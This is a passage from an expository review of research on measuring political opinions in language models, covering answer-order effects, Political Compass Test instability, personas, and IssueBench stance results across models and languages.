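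Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Pew polls behind OpinionQA, and in international surveys with about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. In both, the more evenly a group's answers were divided, the better the models matched it. Among the Pew groups, people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly divided answers within their categories of income, ideology or religion. Santurkar and colleagues had found these groups closest to the base models. People over 65 had the least evenly divided answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least evenly divided answers of any marital status. Both were among the groups the models matched worst.

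This explains the poor match with older people without any assumption about who writes internet text or who rates answers. It also explains why, when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options in OpinionQA, the model closest to the American public was ada, at 0.814, while davinci, also a base model but 500 times larger, scored 0.804. We would expect davinci to score higher if the score measured how much a model had learned about Americans, but not necessarily if it rewards answers close to an even split.

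### How much of OpinionQA survives

The ranking of groups stayed largely the same when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, but this only partly answers the objection. They gave each question a single random order, which stops a preference for A from always favouring the same end of the scale but does not remove the preference from individual answers, as averaging over many orders would. Shuffling also cannot rule out the even-split explanation, because a model that divides its answers evenly does so in any order and would still appear to resemble moderates. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), the source of the international survey data, describes a similar check with similar results, and the same limitation applies to it.

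The check is more informative about text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the two OpenAI models closest to liberals. An evenly split model should have matched moderates best, but liberals were still the closest group after the shuffle. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could be an artefact of order and letter preferences. But a preference for letters has no political direction, so over nearly 1,500 shuffled questions it should favour liberal answers about as often as conservative ones. The researchers also left OpenAI's models out of their reanalysis of the opinion polls because of the cost, so they never tested their suggestion on these two.

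Their objection is therefore strong against the claim that base models share the opinions of moderates and the poor, but much weaker against the claim that some post-trained models lean liberal. Some of their own results support this distinction. With the options in the original order, the link between a group's score and its entropy did not hold for three large post-trained models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct). The researchers still conclude that alignment appears to reflect the groups' entropy in every model and survey they examined.

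### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

People are sensitive to answer order too. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites survey research in which people tended to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they heard it. Santurkar and colleagues mention human order effects as part of the reason scores fell when they shuffled the options, because Pew's respondents had seen the options in their natural order. If models shared these habits, order effects might even make them more realistic stand-ins for survey respondents.

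Tjuatja and colleagues (2023) tested whether questionnaire changes known to sway people would sway nine models in the same way. The changes generally did not, and models post-trained on human feedback were especially unlike people. Even when a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, they also shifted after changes that make no significant difference to people. A correction designed for human surveys would therefore probably not work on a model's answers.

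Later researchers did find one effect that resembles a human one, a preference for the last answer option. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine post-trained models questions from the World Values Survey. They predicted that the models would favour the first option, but all nine favoured the last. Llama 3.1 8B chose one option more than twenty times as often when it was at the bottom of the list as when it was at the top.

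This need not contradict the preference for A, because the two experiments tested different things. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the letters in place, so an option that moved also changed its letter. Rupprecht and colleagues tested position alone. Each option kept its number when it moved, so "1=Very important" was still number 1 at the bottom of the list.

Answer position affects models differently, so no single correction for order could work for all of them. On ordinary multiple-choice test items, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options. With five options, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the middle positions relatively often. Williams and colleagues found a sizeable shift towards later options under persona prompts.

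### Order effects in newer models

Larger models generally give more consistent answers. Rupprecht and colleagues counted how often a model's distribution of answers stayed exactly the same after they changed the wording or the options. For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it often stayed the same on more than half the questions, but for the smallest Llama model it did so on fewer than 5 per cent. Reversing the answer scale was one of the more disruptive changes for all the models.

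The widest recent test of answer order used questions with correct answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took about 14,000 questions from a general-knowledge exam. They put the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, then C, then D, and measured each model's accuracy each time. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions. Models either answered directly or were told to think step by step.

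| Model | English, direct | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that size greatly reduces the problem. Their evidence is mixed for direct answers, since the largest Qwen model did worse than one with 8 billion parameters, but size helps more consistently when the models reason first. They also describe models that write out long reasoning before answering as almost immune, although on the exam they tested this with only two DeepSeek models. GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese shows that a model can be steady in English but not in another language, which matters when comparing its opinions across countries.

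Answer order may affect responses to opinion questions more than responses to exam questions. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes order effects partly to uncertainty between the leading options, and a contentious question has no correct answer to resolve that uncertainty. But post-trained models often give one option nearly all the probability, even on political questions. If they favor that option for its content rather than its position, order should matter little on those questions and more on questions where the model has no firm default.

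Average scores can hide this kind of instability. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test of social bias in which a model could either answer or abstain. Using one fixed order of the answer options instead of averaging over three orders changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8 per cent of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining when the options were reordered.

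*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) includes a small check that shows how answer order can change a comparison between groups. Three recent models simulated younger and older Europeans, and the answer options were reversed in half the runs. For one model, Terra, the estimated age gap in loneliness went from 0.5 to −1.667, so the other age group appeared lonelier. For the other two models, the gap grew but kept its direction. Each figure comes from only six answers per age group, which is too few to estimate how large order effects usually are.

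Ahnert and colleagues found that reading a model's written answer instead of its letter probabilities reduces the problem, but letter probabilities are still used. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) examines "decision models", which return a probability for each option as their normal output.

Didenko and colleagues regard changing the order of the options as the one practical remedy for models that return only text, because statistical corrections need probabilities that companies rarely provide. With two options, this only doubles the number of queries. It can also work better than repeating the same prompt at the same cost. In one comparison they cite, with GPT-4 as the judge, three repeats in each of several balanced orders gave 62.5 per cent agreement, while six repeats in a single order gave 60.9 per cent. Survey software such as *QSTN* (2025) can now randomise or reverse the options automatically.

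## The Political Compass Test under changes of wording

Researchers can also reword a question while keeping its meaning and answer options the same. Much of the evidence on how this affects language models comes from the Political Compass Test, a quiz online since 2001. Of its 62 propositions, 14 are about the economy, 18 about personal values and 12 about wider society, and the rest concern the respondent's country, religion and sex. Some are plainly political ("The rich are too highly taxed") and others much less so ("Astrology accurately explains many things"). The test gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. The coordinates below list the economic score first, and negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

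### Early results

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, typed the propositions into ChatGPT within weeks of its release and told it to use only the four listed answers. ChatGPT scored as left-libertarian, at around (−7, −5). The result stayed in the same quadrant when they repeated the test unchanged, reversed the order of the propositions, added polite phrases, negated each proposition or translated everything into Spanish.

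Negation is the most demanding of these checks, because a model that agrees with both a proposition and its opposite gives answers that score on opposite sides of the scale. Röttger and colleagues point out that ChatGPT looked considerably more centrist on the negated test. Its answers were steadier on 38 concrete policy statements from a German voting advice application, where its match with the Greens was 72.4 per cent in the original wording and 75 per cent after negation.

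In a later and much larger survey, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political quizzes to 24 conversational models, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test the models averaged (−3.69, −4.19), and nearly all the other quizzes also put most of them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as moderates. Five base models scored close to the centre on the compass, but so did randomly chosen answers, and 42 per cent of the base models' replies contained no usable answer.

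The early studies agree less than their headlines suggest. Röttger and colleagues' review lists three very different results for text-davinci-003, one of the models in OpinionQA. The model scored around (−5, −5) with a forced-choice prompt, around (0, −4) when researchers let it answer freely and then classified the text, and around (2, 3), on the authoritarian right, when it answered a Bangla translation freely.

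### Forced and unforced answers

Röttger and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much such results depend on the prompt. In the first, they showed ten models each proposition and its four options without requiring a choice, and counted an answer as valid only if it picked one option. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave one for only one of the 62 propositions. The highest rate of valid answers was 75.8 per cent, from a version of Mistral 7B.

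The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. The model stressed in 95 of them that it could not express an opinion, but it refused outright in only 6. It argued both sides of the proposition in 63 and only one side in 22. The one-sided answers matter for measuring slant because a model can disclaim all opinions and still argue for one side.

Next, Röttger and colleagues added four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the strongest said that if it didn't, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two versions of GPT-4 rarely complied with any of them. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but largely stopped answering when the prompt included threats, while one Mistral model complied every time.

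These results measure how often models chose any option at all, so they do not show that threats change a model's politics. They do support the objection that a forced choice is weak evidence about a model's opinions. In Rozado's survey, GPT-4 gave invalid answers 33 per cent of the time even when asked to pick an option, and he repeated each question up to ten times until he got a valid answer.

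### Ten ways of asking

To test paraphrase robustness, Röttger and colleagues took the two models that complied most readily, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and changed only the phrase that introduced each proposition. They used ten versions, such as "What is your view on" and "State your opinion on". The wordings that produced the most distant scores for each model were these:

| Model | Introductory phrase | Economic | Social |
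|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive" | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on" | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | "What is your perspective on" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | "How do you perceive" | −6.0 | −3.5 |

No phrase had a consistent political effect. "Perceive" brought GPT-3.5 closest to the centre and took Mistral furthest to the economic left.

GPT-3.5 moved 1.7 points on the economic axis and 2.5 on the social axis, a straight-line distance of about 3 points. In 2020, the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump closer together than that. Röttger and colleagues also describe GPT-3.5 as becoming 117.1 per cent more left-leaning, but the percentage is large because the starting score was close to zero, and the economic shift covered less than a tenth of the scale.

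*Navigating the digital spectrum* makes it possible to estimate how many answers had to change. The researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and inferred the test's secret weights from the resulting scores. On 50 held-out sets, their reconstruction was typically wrong by about 0.003 points. The reconstruction assigns 18 propositions to the economic axis and 43 to the social axis. The remaining proposition, about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, has no effect on either score.

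Changing an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the economic score by 1.11 points for an average economic proposition, and the social score by 0.47 for an average social one. GPT-3.5's shift could therefore come from two economic and five or six social answers switching from one extreme to the other, or from more numerous but milder changes. Two more economic switches in the opposite direction would have moved its economic score from −1.5 into the right-wing half.

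Scored with the same weights, random answers have a standard deviation of about 2.0 on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so a single result of (−1.5, −1.9) is not very different from chance. But all ten wordings put GPT-3.5 in the left-libertarian quadrant, and ten independent sets of random answers would all land there less than once in a million attempts. The direction of its lean was therefore real, although its position within the quadrant depended heavily on the prompt.

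Answers to individual propositions were less consistent. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found that varying the prompt had strong effects.

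### Writing instead of choosing

In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave the same two models the open-ended tasks described earlier, such as writing an opinion piece, using ten prompts that still required a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition.

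Röttger and colleagues conclude that free text made both models more right-leaning on the economy and more libertarian on social questions. Their percentages are based on small numbers of changes. On the economy, 4 of 6 changes for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral were towards the right. On social questions, 11 of 13 changes for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral were in the libertarian direction. The social shift may also partly reflect how the test is written. Agreement is the authoritarian answer to most of its social propositions, so a model that disagrees more often will tend to look more libertarian.

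Free text reduced the contradictions between prompts, but GPT-3.5 still took both sides on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10, depending on the situation the prompt described.

### Three hundred versions of the test

Ten wordings are enough to show that a score is unstable, but too few to show how much of the instability comes from each part of the prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 300 versions of the prompt each. The versions varied the language (14 in all), the instructions, the introductory context, the answer labels, and the order of the options, among other things. There were far too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers chose versions in which each language, each set of instructions, and so on appeared about equally often. They also ran the models at three levels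 of numerical precision, because developers often lower the precision to save memory.

For each proposition they recorded the probability of each answer label and calculated the average score those probabilities implied. This let them split the variance of a coordinate C into two parts, where s is a version of the prompt:

Var(C) = average over s of Var(C | s) + variance over s of E(C | s)

The first part, which the study calls response entropy, is the variation that would remain if a researcher repeated exactly the same prompt and sampled a new answer each time. The second part, prompt sensitivity, is the variation in the average score from one prompt to another. Suppose a model averages −2 with one wording and −4 with another, and its answers to each wording have a variance of 1. Response entropy is then 1. Each average is one point from the overall mean of −3, so prompt sensitivity is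 also 1, and the total variance is 2.

Lowering the temperature reduced the larger models' response entropy but increased their prompt sensitivity, so their overall reliability stayed roughly the same. At temperature zero, a small rewording that tips a slight preference from "agree" to "disagree" reverses the answer completely. Röttger and colleagues used temperature zero, so the changes they found between wordings may be larger than they would have been with averaged probabilities.

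Changing the language of the prompt had one of the largest effects, often moving a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instructions, the type of answer label and the order of the options also mattered. Whether the question came before or after the options mattered less than language, and numerical precision had the smallest effect in the larger models. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test usually moved it slightly towards the centre.

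Some changes in procedure had much larger effects. In a separate English-only experiment, models wrote a free answer before choosing the option that best matched it. Qwen models did this with and without an explicit reasoning stage.

| Change | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer first, compared with choosing directly | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| Reasoning and free answer first, compared with choosing directly | −1.91 | −1.54 |
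| Qwen's reasoning mode on, compared with off | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Telling a model in the free-answer test to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter" | −0.01 to +0.81 | +0.59 to +3.12 |

The first two comparisons use only 12 exactly matching prompts per model, and the uncertainty ranges for the first include zero. The third uses many more, but the two Qwen modes also had different sampling settings, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Qwen's scores also varied less from prompt to prompt with reasoning, and the typical spread on the social axis fell by almost half.

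These free-text shifts went towards the economic left, whereas Röttger and colleagues found a shift to the right, so free text evidently has no single political effect. The two studies used different models and set different tasks, with one asking for an opinion piece and the other for an explanation before selecting an answer.

The instruction to accept each premise mostly made models more likely to agree with any proposition. On a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, it raised agreement that "our race" has superior qualities by an average of 1.32 points, and agreement with the proposition about astrology by 1.20. A higher authoritarian score after this instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model is more authoritarian.

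Constant answers can distort the social score even more. A model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about (0, +4.4) by the study's calculation, which would look strongly authoritarian. The size of that score is plausible, but its direction is puzzling. Someone who strongly disagrees with everything rejects spanking, the death penalty and the need for children to learn discipline, and so ought to get a libertarian score of about the same size. If so, a general tendency to disagree would produce the libertarian half of the left-libertarian result that most studies report.

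The researchers averaged over normal and reversed option orders, which cancels a tendency to choose the first option but not a tendency to choose "disagree". They also measured how often a model's most probable answer fell on the left or libertarian side. For the social axis, they calculated this share separately for propositions where agreement is libertarian and those where it is authoritarian, then averaged the two, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.50. The largest Gemma model scored 0.70 and the largest Qwen model 0.69, so a tendency to disagree cannot explain their libertarian lean. On the economic axis they scored 0.71 and 0.67. Even in these models, roughly three in ten answers pointed the other way.

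### Scores near the centre

The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, scored close to (0, 0) even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost 80 per cent of the propositions. Exactly half of its answers fell on the left or libertarian side, as they would if it ignored the content of the propositions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* attributes its central position to a failure to respond to that content.

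A model can also score near the centre because its strong positions cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which analysed political conversations, found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a moderate average because it was conservative on security and liberal on social justice. Its users would get answers slanted in both directions, which an average near zero would not show.

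When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its answers became milder but only slightly more balanced. The share of economic propositions on which it chose a "strongly" option fell from 61 to 21 per cent, while the share of answers on the left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent. On the social axis, the libertarian share hardly changed.

The centre of the chart is not the average opinion of any population either. The test seems to have changed little since 2001, and a position that was contentious then may now be ordinary. A score of (−3, −4) places a model relative to the test's own midpoint, so the model is not necessarily to the left of its users.

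### Personas on the compass

Telling the larger models to play a role moved their scores much further than changes of wording did. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 with no persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics, and −7.42 as a Marxist. The smallest Gemma model stayed near the centre whatever its role. Detailed descriptions of a persona's principles produced more extreme scores than short labels, but only in the larger models.

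The authoritarian-left persona was the hardest to produce. On average across the seven largest models, 74 per cent of economic answers went in the requested left-wing direction, but only 48 per cent of social answers went in the authoritarian direction. Refusals do not explain this, since they made up about 0.04 per cent of the written answers to the social propositions. In one example, the largest Gemma model, playing an authoritarian leftist, rejected the claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity.

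That is arguably a good performance of the role, because many of the test's authoritarian answers concern race, religion and sexual morality, and a communist who believes in a powerful state could reject them without contradiction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* leaves open whether the difficulty comes from the test, the training text or later safety training. An earlier study, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), found that GPT-3.5 had difficulty separating libertarian from authoritarian roles, while GPT-4 was better at adopting roles that conflicted with its default.

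### Does the arrow spin?

Röttger and colleagues likened the test to a spinning arrow and concluded that researchers should make only local claims, limited to the setting they tested. Rozado objects that the results keep pointing the same way across models, quizzes and repeated attempts. When he repeated a quiz in his survey, the scores typically varied by only about 8 per cent of their average. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on his finding to defend the compass as a consistent way to compare large numbers of models.

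Both sets of results can be right, because the experiments varied the wording differently. Rozado drew a new introduction and ending at random for every proposition, so the effects of individual phrases largely averaged out within each attempt. Röttger and colleagues used the same phrase throughout the test, so its effect could accumulate. The low variation Rozado found shows that an average over many wordings is repeatable, but a model could still change its answer when a user rephrases a question.

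Röttger and colleagues also say that models are far more unstable than people, but they did not test any people. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models and 165 participants about controversial topics, rewording questions or asking several about the same topic. Large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were at least as consistent as the participants. In the full dataset of about 8,000 questions in four languages, models were also fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones.

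This is good evidence that not every answer is an accident of wording. However, Moore and colleagues measured whether a model's answer probabilities stayed similar, so a model that always divides its probability evenly among the answers would count as perfectly consistent. This may be partly why base models scored as more consistent than assistants.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter test to 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. They paraphrased each statement, negated it, replaced it with its opposite and swapped the answer labels, and they sampled 30 answers to every prompt. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and −1 means that every answer reversed. Between original and paraphrased statements, Llama 2 70B scored 0.89, almost the same as six human participants at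 0.90, while Llama 2 7B scored 0.52. Negation should have produced a score near −1, but the participants scored −0.69 and Llama 2 70B only −0.36. Even a model that is robust to paraphrase can therefore fail to reverse its answer when a statement is negated.

Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model passed every test. The remaining answers were closer to the positions of left-wing parties than to those of right-wing parties, and the researchers consider this finding reliable for the two largest models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Because they discarded unstable answers, their results cover only the positions a model holds firmly and leave out other answers it might give a user.

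Together with the results for Gemma and Qwen, this supports a broader claim than Röttger and colleagues allow, namely that the larger assistants in these studies leaned left on average across many ways of asking. But these results do not justify treating one pair of coordinates as a model's ideology, or predicting its answer on a particular issue from its overall lean. The large models in Ceron and colleagues' study, for example, favoured environmental protection and a bigger welfare state, but also supported law-and-order policies associated with the right and had no clear position on restricting migration.

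## IssueBench: the stances models take when asked to write

People often ask chatbots for essays, speeches or social media posts about political subjects, but seldom give them political quizzes. A user who requests an essay on carbon emissions may receive an argument for one side without having asked for the model's opinion, and may pass it on to other readers. Röttger and four of his co-authors turned to such requests after criticising forced-choice tests, and *IssueBench* measures the stances of the texts that models write in response.

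### Prompts from real conversations

The researchers began with about 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They removed messages that were not in English or were clearly irrelevant, such as programming questions, and GPT-4 identified about 32,100 of the rest as political. A clustering program grouped these messages by subject. Discarding spam, very toxic material and some other material left 212 issues, ranging from the legalisation of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars.

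About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned them into templates by replacing the subject with a blank and deleting words that favoured a side. They kept the users' spelling mistakes, so a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. The students had to change more than the subject in just over half the messages, so the templates are more politically neutral than what people sent.

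IssueBench combines 3,916 templates with 212 issues. Each issue comes in a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"), which makes 2,490,576 prompts in total. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates in their tests, or 636,000 prompts per model. They tested ten models, all now old: eight in November 2024, and Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3 in July 2025.

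### Labelling the texts

Llama 3.1 70B labelled every text as only favourable to the issue, mostly favourable, neutral or ambivalent, mostly unfavourable, or only unfavourable. "Mostly" meant that roughly 90 per cent of the text took one side, with a brief mention of the other. Refusals had their own label.

The researchers checked the model's labels against human labels for 500 texts. The model's average F1 score was 0.77, where 1 means that a classifier finds every text that belongs in a category and puts no others there. In most of its mistakes, the model confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raised the score to 0.88. Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the models tested, so any slant it has could have affected both the texts and the labels, though the comparison with human labels reduces this concern.

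A second check, on 900 texts from the final experiment, better shows how the errors might affect the results. Llama mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one, or the reverse, in only 5 of 712 cases. It was less reliable with neutral texts, labelling 34 of 157 as taking a side. Those errors went in both directions, 22 favourable and 12 unfavourable, so they could not create a majority stance on an issue where a model wrote only neutral texts, though they could where a stance was already close to a majority.

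### Default stances

Röttger and colleagues define default stance bias as a consistent stance in a model's texts when the prompts did not ask for one. They counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half its texts under the neutral version had the same label. The table gives the number of issues, out of 212, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Favourable majority | Neutral majority | Unfavourable majority | Total |
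|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 160 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 171 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 171 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 50 | 63 | 46 | 159 |
| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 78 | 37 | 174 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 180 |

All ten models had a clear stance on more than 70 per cent of the issues, but this includes issues on which their writing was consistently neutral. GPT-4o-mini favoured a side on 111 issues, or 52 per cent, and the other nine models did so on 43 to 50 per cent. The count also leaves out some one-sided writing, since a model whose texts were 45 per cent "only favourable" and 45 per cent "mostly favourable" would have no majority stance.

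Nearly everyone would want some of these stances. The list includes 25 issues about crime or hateful ideology, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, and GPT-4o-mini wrote most negatively about issues of this kind. But even if all 25 are among its 111 one-sided issues, it favoured a side on 86 of the other 187.

On disputed subjects, GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion and the ethics of genetic engineering, but it consistently argued for gender-inclusive language and the reduction of carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided. The phrasing of the topics may explain part of the difference. "The ethics of" something invites a discussion of both sides, whereas "the reduction of carbon emissions" names a goal, and it is easy to end up arguing for a goal when writing about it.

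### Asking for one side

The positive and negative versions test whether a model will write what the user wants. Röttger and colleagues call a consistent failure to do so distorted stance bias. GPT-4o-mini complied most often. It wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt called the issue good, and consistently unfavourable texts on 197 when the prompt called it bad. The smallest Qwen and OLMo models complied on about 58 to 60 per cent of issues in each direction.

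When models failed to take the requested stance, they rarely took the opposite one. Across all the tests, only one model did so in most of its texts, and only on one issue. Some failures were refusals. The smallest Llama model mostly refused on 24 issues when they were framed positively, which is unsurprising because they include racism and the Holocaust. Other cases may not be failures, because the counting rule again treats "only" and "mostly" as different stances.

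Hedging was much more common. For 77 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote favourable texts that briefly mentioned drawbacks when told that the issue was good. Grok-3-mini did so for 105, almost half the list. Röttger and colleagues regard this as a mild distortion because users get a perspective they did not request, though someone writing an essay might welcome the caveat. The counts are probably somewhat too high, because in the two checks against human labels, Llama classed about a quarter of the wholly favourable texts as "mostly favourable" but made the opposite mistake with only about a tenth of the mostly favourable ones.

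The models were harder to steer away from a strong default. Issues with a larger share of wholly favourable texts under the neutral version also tended to have a larger share under the positive version (a correlation of 0.75) and a smaller share of wholly unfavourable texts under the negative version (−0.58). A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that one share predicts the other exactly, and 0 that there is no linear relationship.

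Uncontested issues may account for part of this. Any model can condemn racism, and few will praise it by default, so issues like racism strengthen the negative correlation but don't show how models handle contested politics. But the same asymmetry appears on contested issues in a newer model. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked GPT 5.4 mini for texts on each side of several disputes and scored them from 0 (neutral) to 2 (wholly one-sided). Texts requested in favour of urgent climate action averaged 1.98 in that direction, while those requested for the other side averaged only 1.00. The averages were 1.82 for texts requested in favour of immigration and 0.85 for those against it. The difference was smaller and reversed for AI, with averages of 1.38 for texts requested to welcome it and 1.74 for those requested to distrust it.

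### How alike the models are

For each pair of models, Röttger and colleagues compared the shares of texts under each label, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the two models' distributions on an issue, M is the average of the two, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the census test. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

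Averaged over the 212 issues, the divergence was below 0.01 for models from the same family and below 0.03 for the least similar pair, DeepSeek-v3 and a Qwen model. The researchers call this an extremely high degree of similarity. However, the measure stays small until distributions are quite far apart. If 60 per cent of one model's texts were favourable and 40 per cent neutral, and the other model had these shares reversed, the divergence would be 0.029. An average just under 0.03 could therefore mean differences of about 20 percentage points on every issue. Models from the same family typically had a divergence of about 0.003, or about 6 points by the same calculation, so "nearly identical" describes them better than it describes models from different companies.

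This helps reconcile *IssueBench* with the forced-choice results of Triedman and Shmatikov, who found nine models in near-unanimous agreement on only 26 of 107 issues. They counted models as agreeing only if every pair was within 10 percentage points, a much stricter standard. Their test also didn't allow neutral answers, and neutral texts account for much of the agreement in *IssueBench*. Forcing a choice can turn a slight difference into a complete disagreement. Seven of their models overwhelmingly chose to withdraw the American penny from circulation, while Llama 3.1 8B chose to keep it every time. Models can also differ when they write freely. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), which used Swedish writing tasks built on the *IssueBench* templates, found that ChatGPT was neutral more often than five other recent models and that Grok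 differed most on subjects such as migration and crime.

The clearest exceptions in *IssueBench* concerned Chinese politics. Most models wrote negatively about internet restrictions in China, but Qwen often wrote neutrally. It also usually wrote favourably about China's political system and almost never unfavourably. Qwen was the only Chinese model family in the original test. The researchers later added DeepSeek-v3, another Chinese model, and it behaved in much the same way, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen.

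*IssueBench* is in English, so it could not show how much the language of the prompt matters. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) translated 100 *IssueBench* templates into Chinese. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write about 60 issues from news coverage of the two countries. The table gives the percentages of favourable and unfavourable texts on the 30 issues about China.

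| Model | English, favourable | English, unfavourable | Chinese, favourable | Chinese, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2 | 33.4 | 31.3 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9 | 39.7 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 12.8 | 27.1 | 39.0 | 10.8 |

In English, all four models were more often critical of China than favourable. In Chinese, every model became more favourable, and GPT-4o-mini ended up closer to the Chinese models than to Llama. Across all 60 issues, changing the language shifted stances slightly more on average than changing the model's country of origin (divergences of 0.066 and 0.056). *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, on disputes between countries with different languages, the nine models it tested tended to support the side whose language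 the prompt used.

### Distance from Democrats and Republicans

A one-sided text is not necessarily a partisan one. To compare models with voters, Röttger and colleagues used the website iSideWith, where visitors answer yes or no to political questions. Twenty of its questions matched *IssueBench* issues. For each, the researchers scored the models' texts and self-described Democratic and Republican voters from −1 to 1 (the share in favour minus the share against). They then calculated

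distance = average over the 20 issues of | model's score − voters' score |

On average, the models' distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans, out of a possible 2. A distance of 0.27 is what would result if 13 to 14 of every 100 people switched from one side to the other, and 0.77 is what would result if 38 to 39 did. The models were also similar to one another here, with distances ranging from 0.25 to 0.29 for Democrats and from 0.72 to 0.81 for Republicans. Grok-3-mini was the nearest to Republicans.

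All the models were closer to Democrats than to American users of the site as a whole, and on 17 of the 20 issues they were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On same-sex marriage, for example, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, while Republican voters scored −0.24. On 8 issues, though, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, mostly in a progressive direction.

The voters chose to visit a political quiz website, so they may hold firmer partisan views than most voters in their parties, which would exaggerate the difference between the two distances. This bias seems unlikely to reverse a result that held on 17 issues. The choice of issues is a more serious limitation. These 20 were the ones that appeared in both lists, and they tend to divide the parties. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning models also supported law-and-order policies associated with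 the right, so a list with more such policies could produce a narrower gap.

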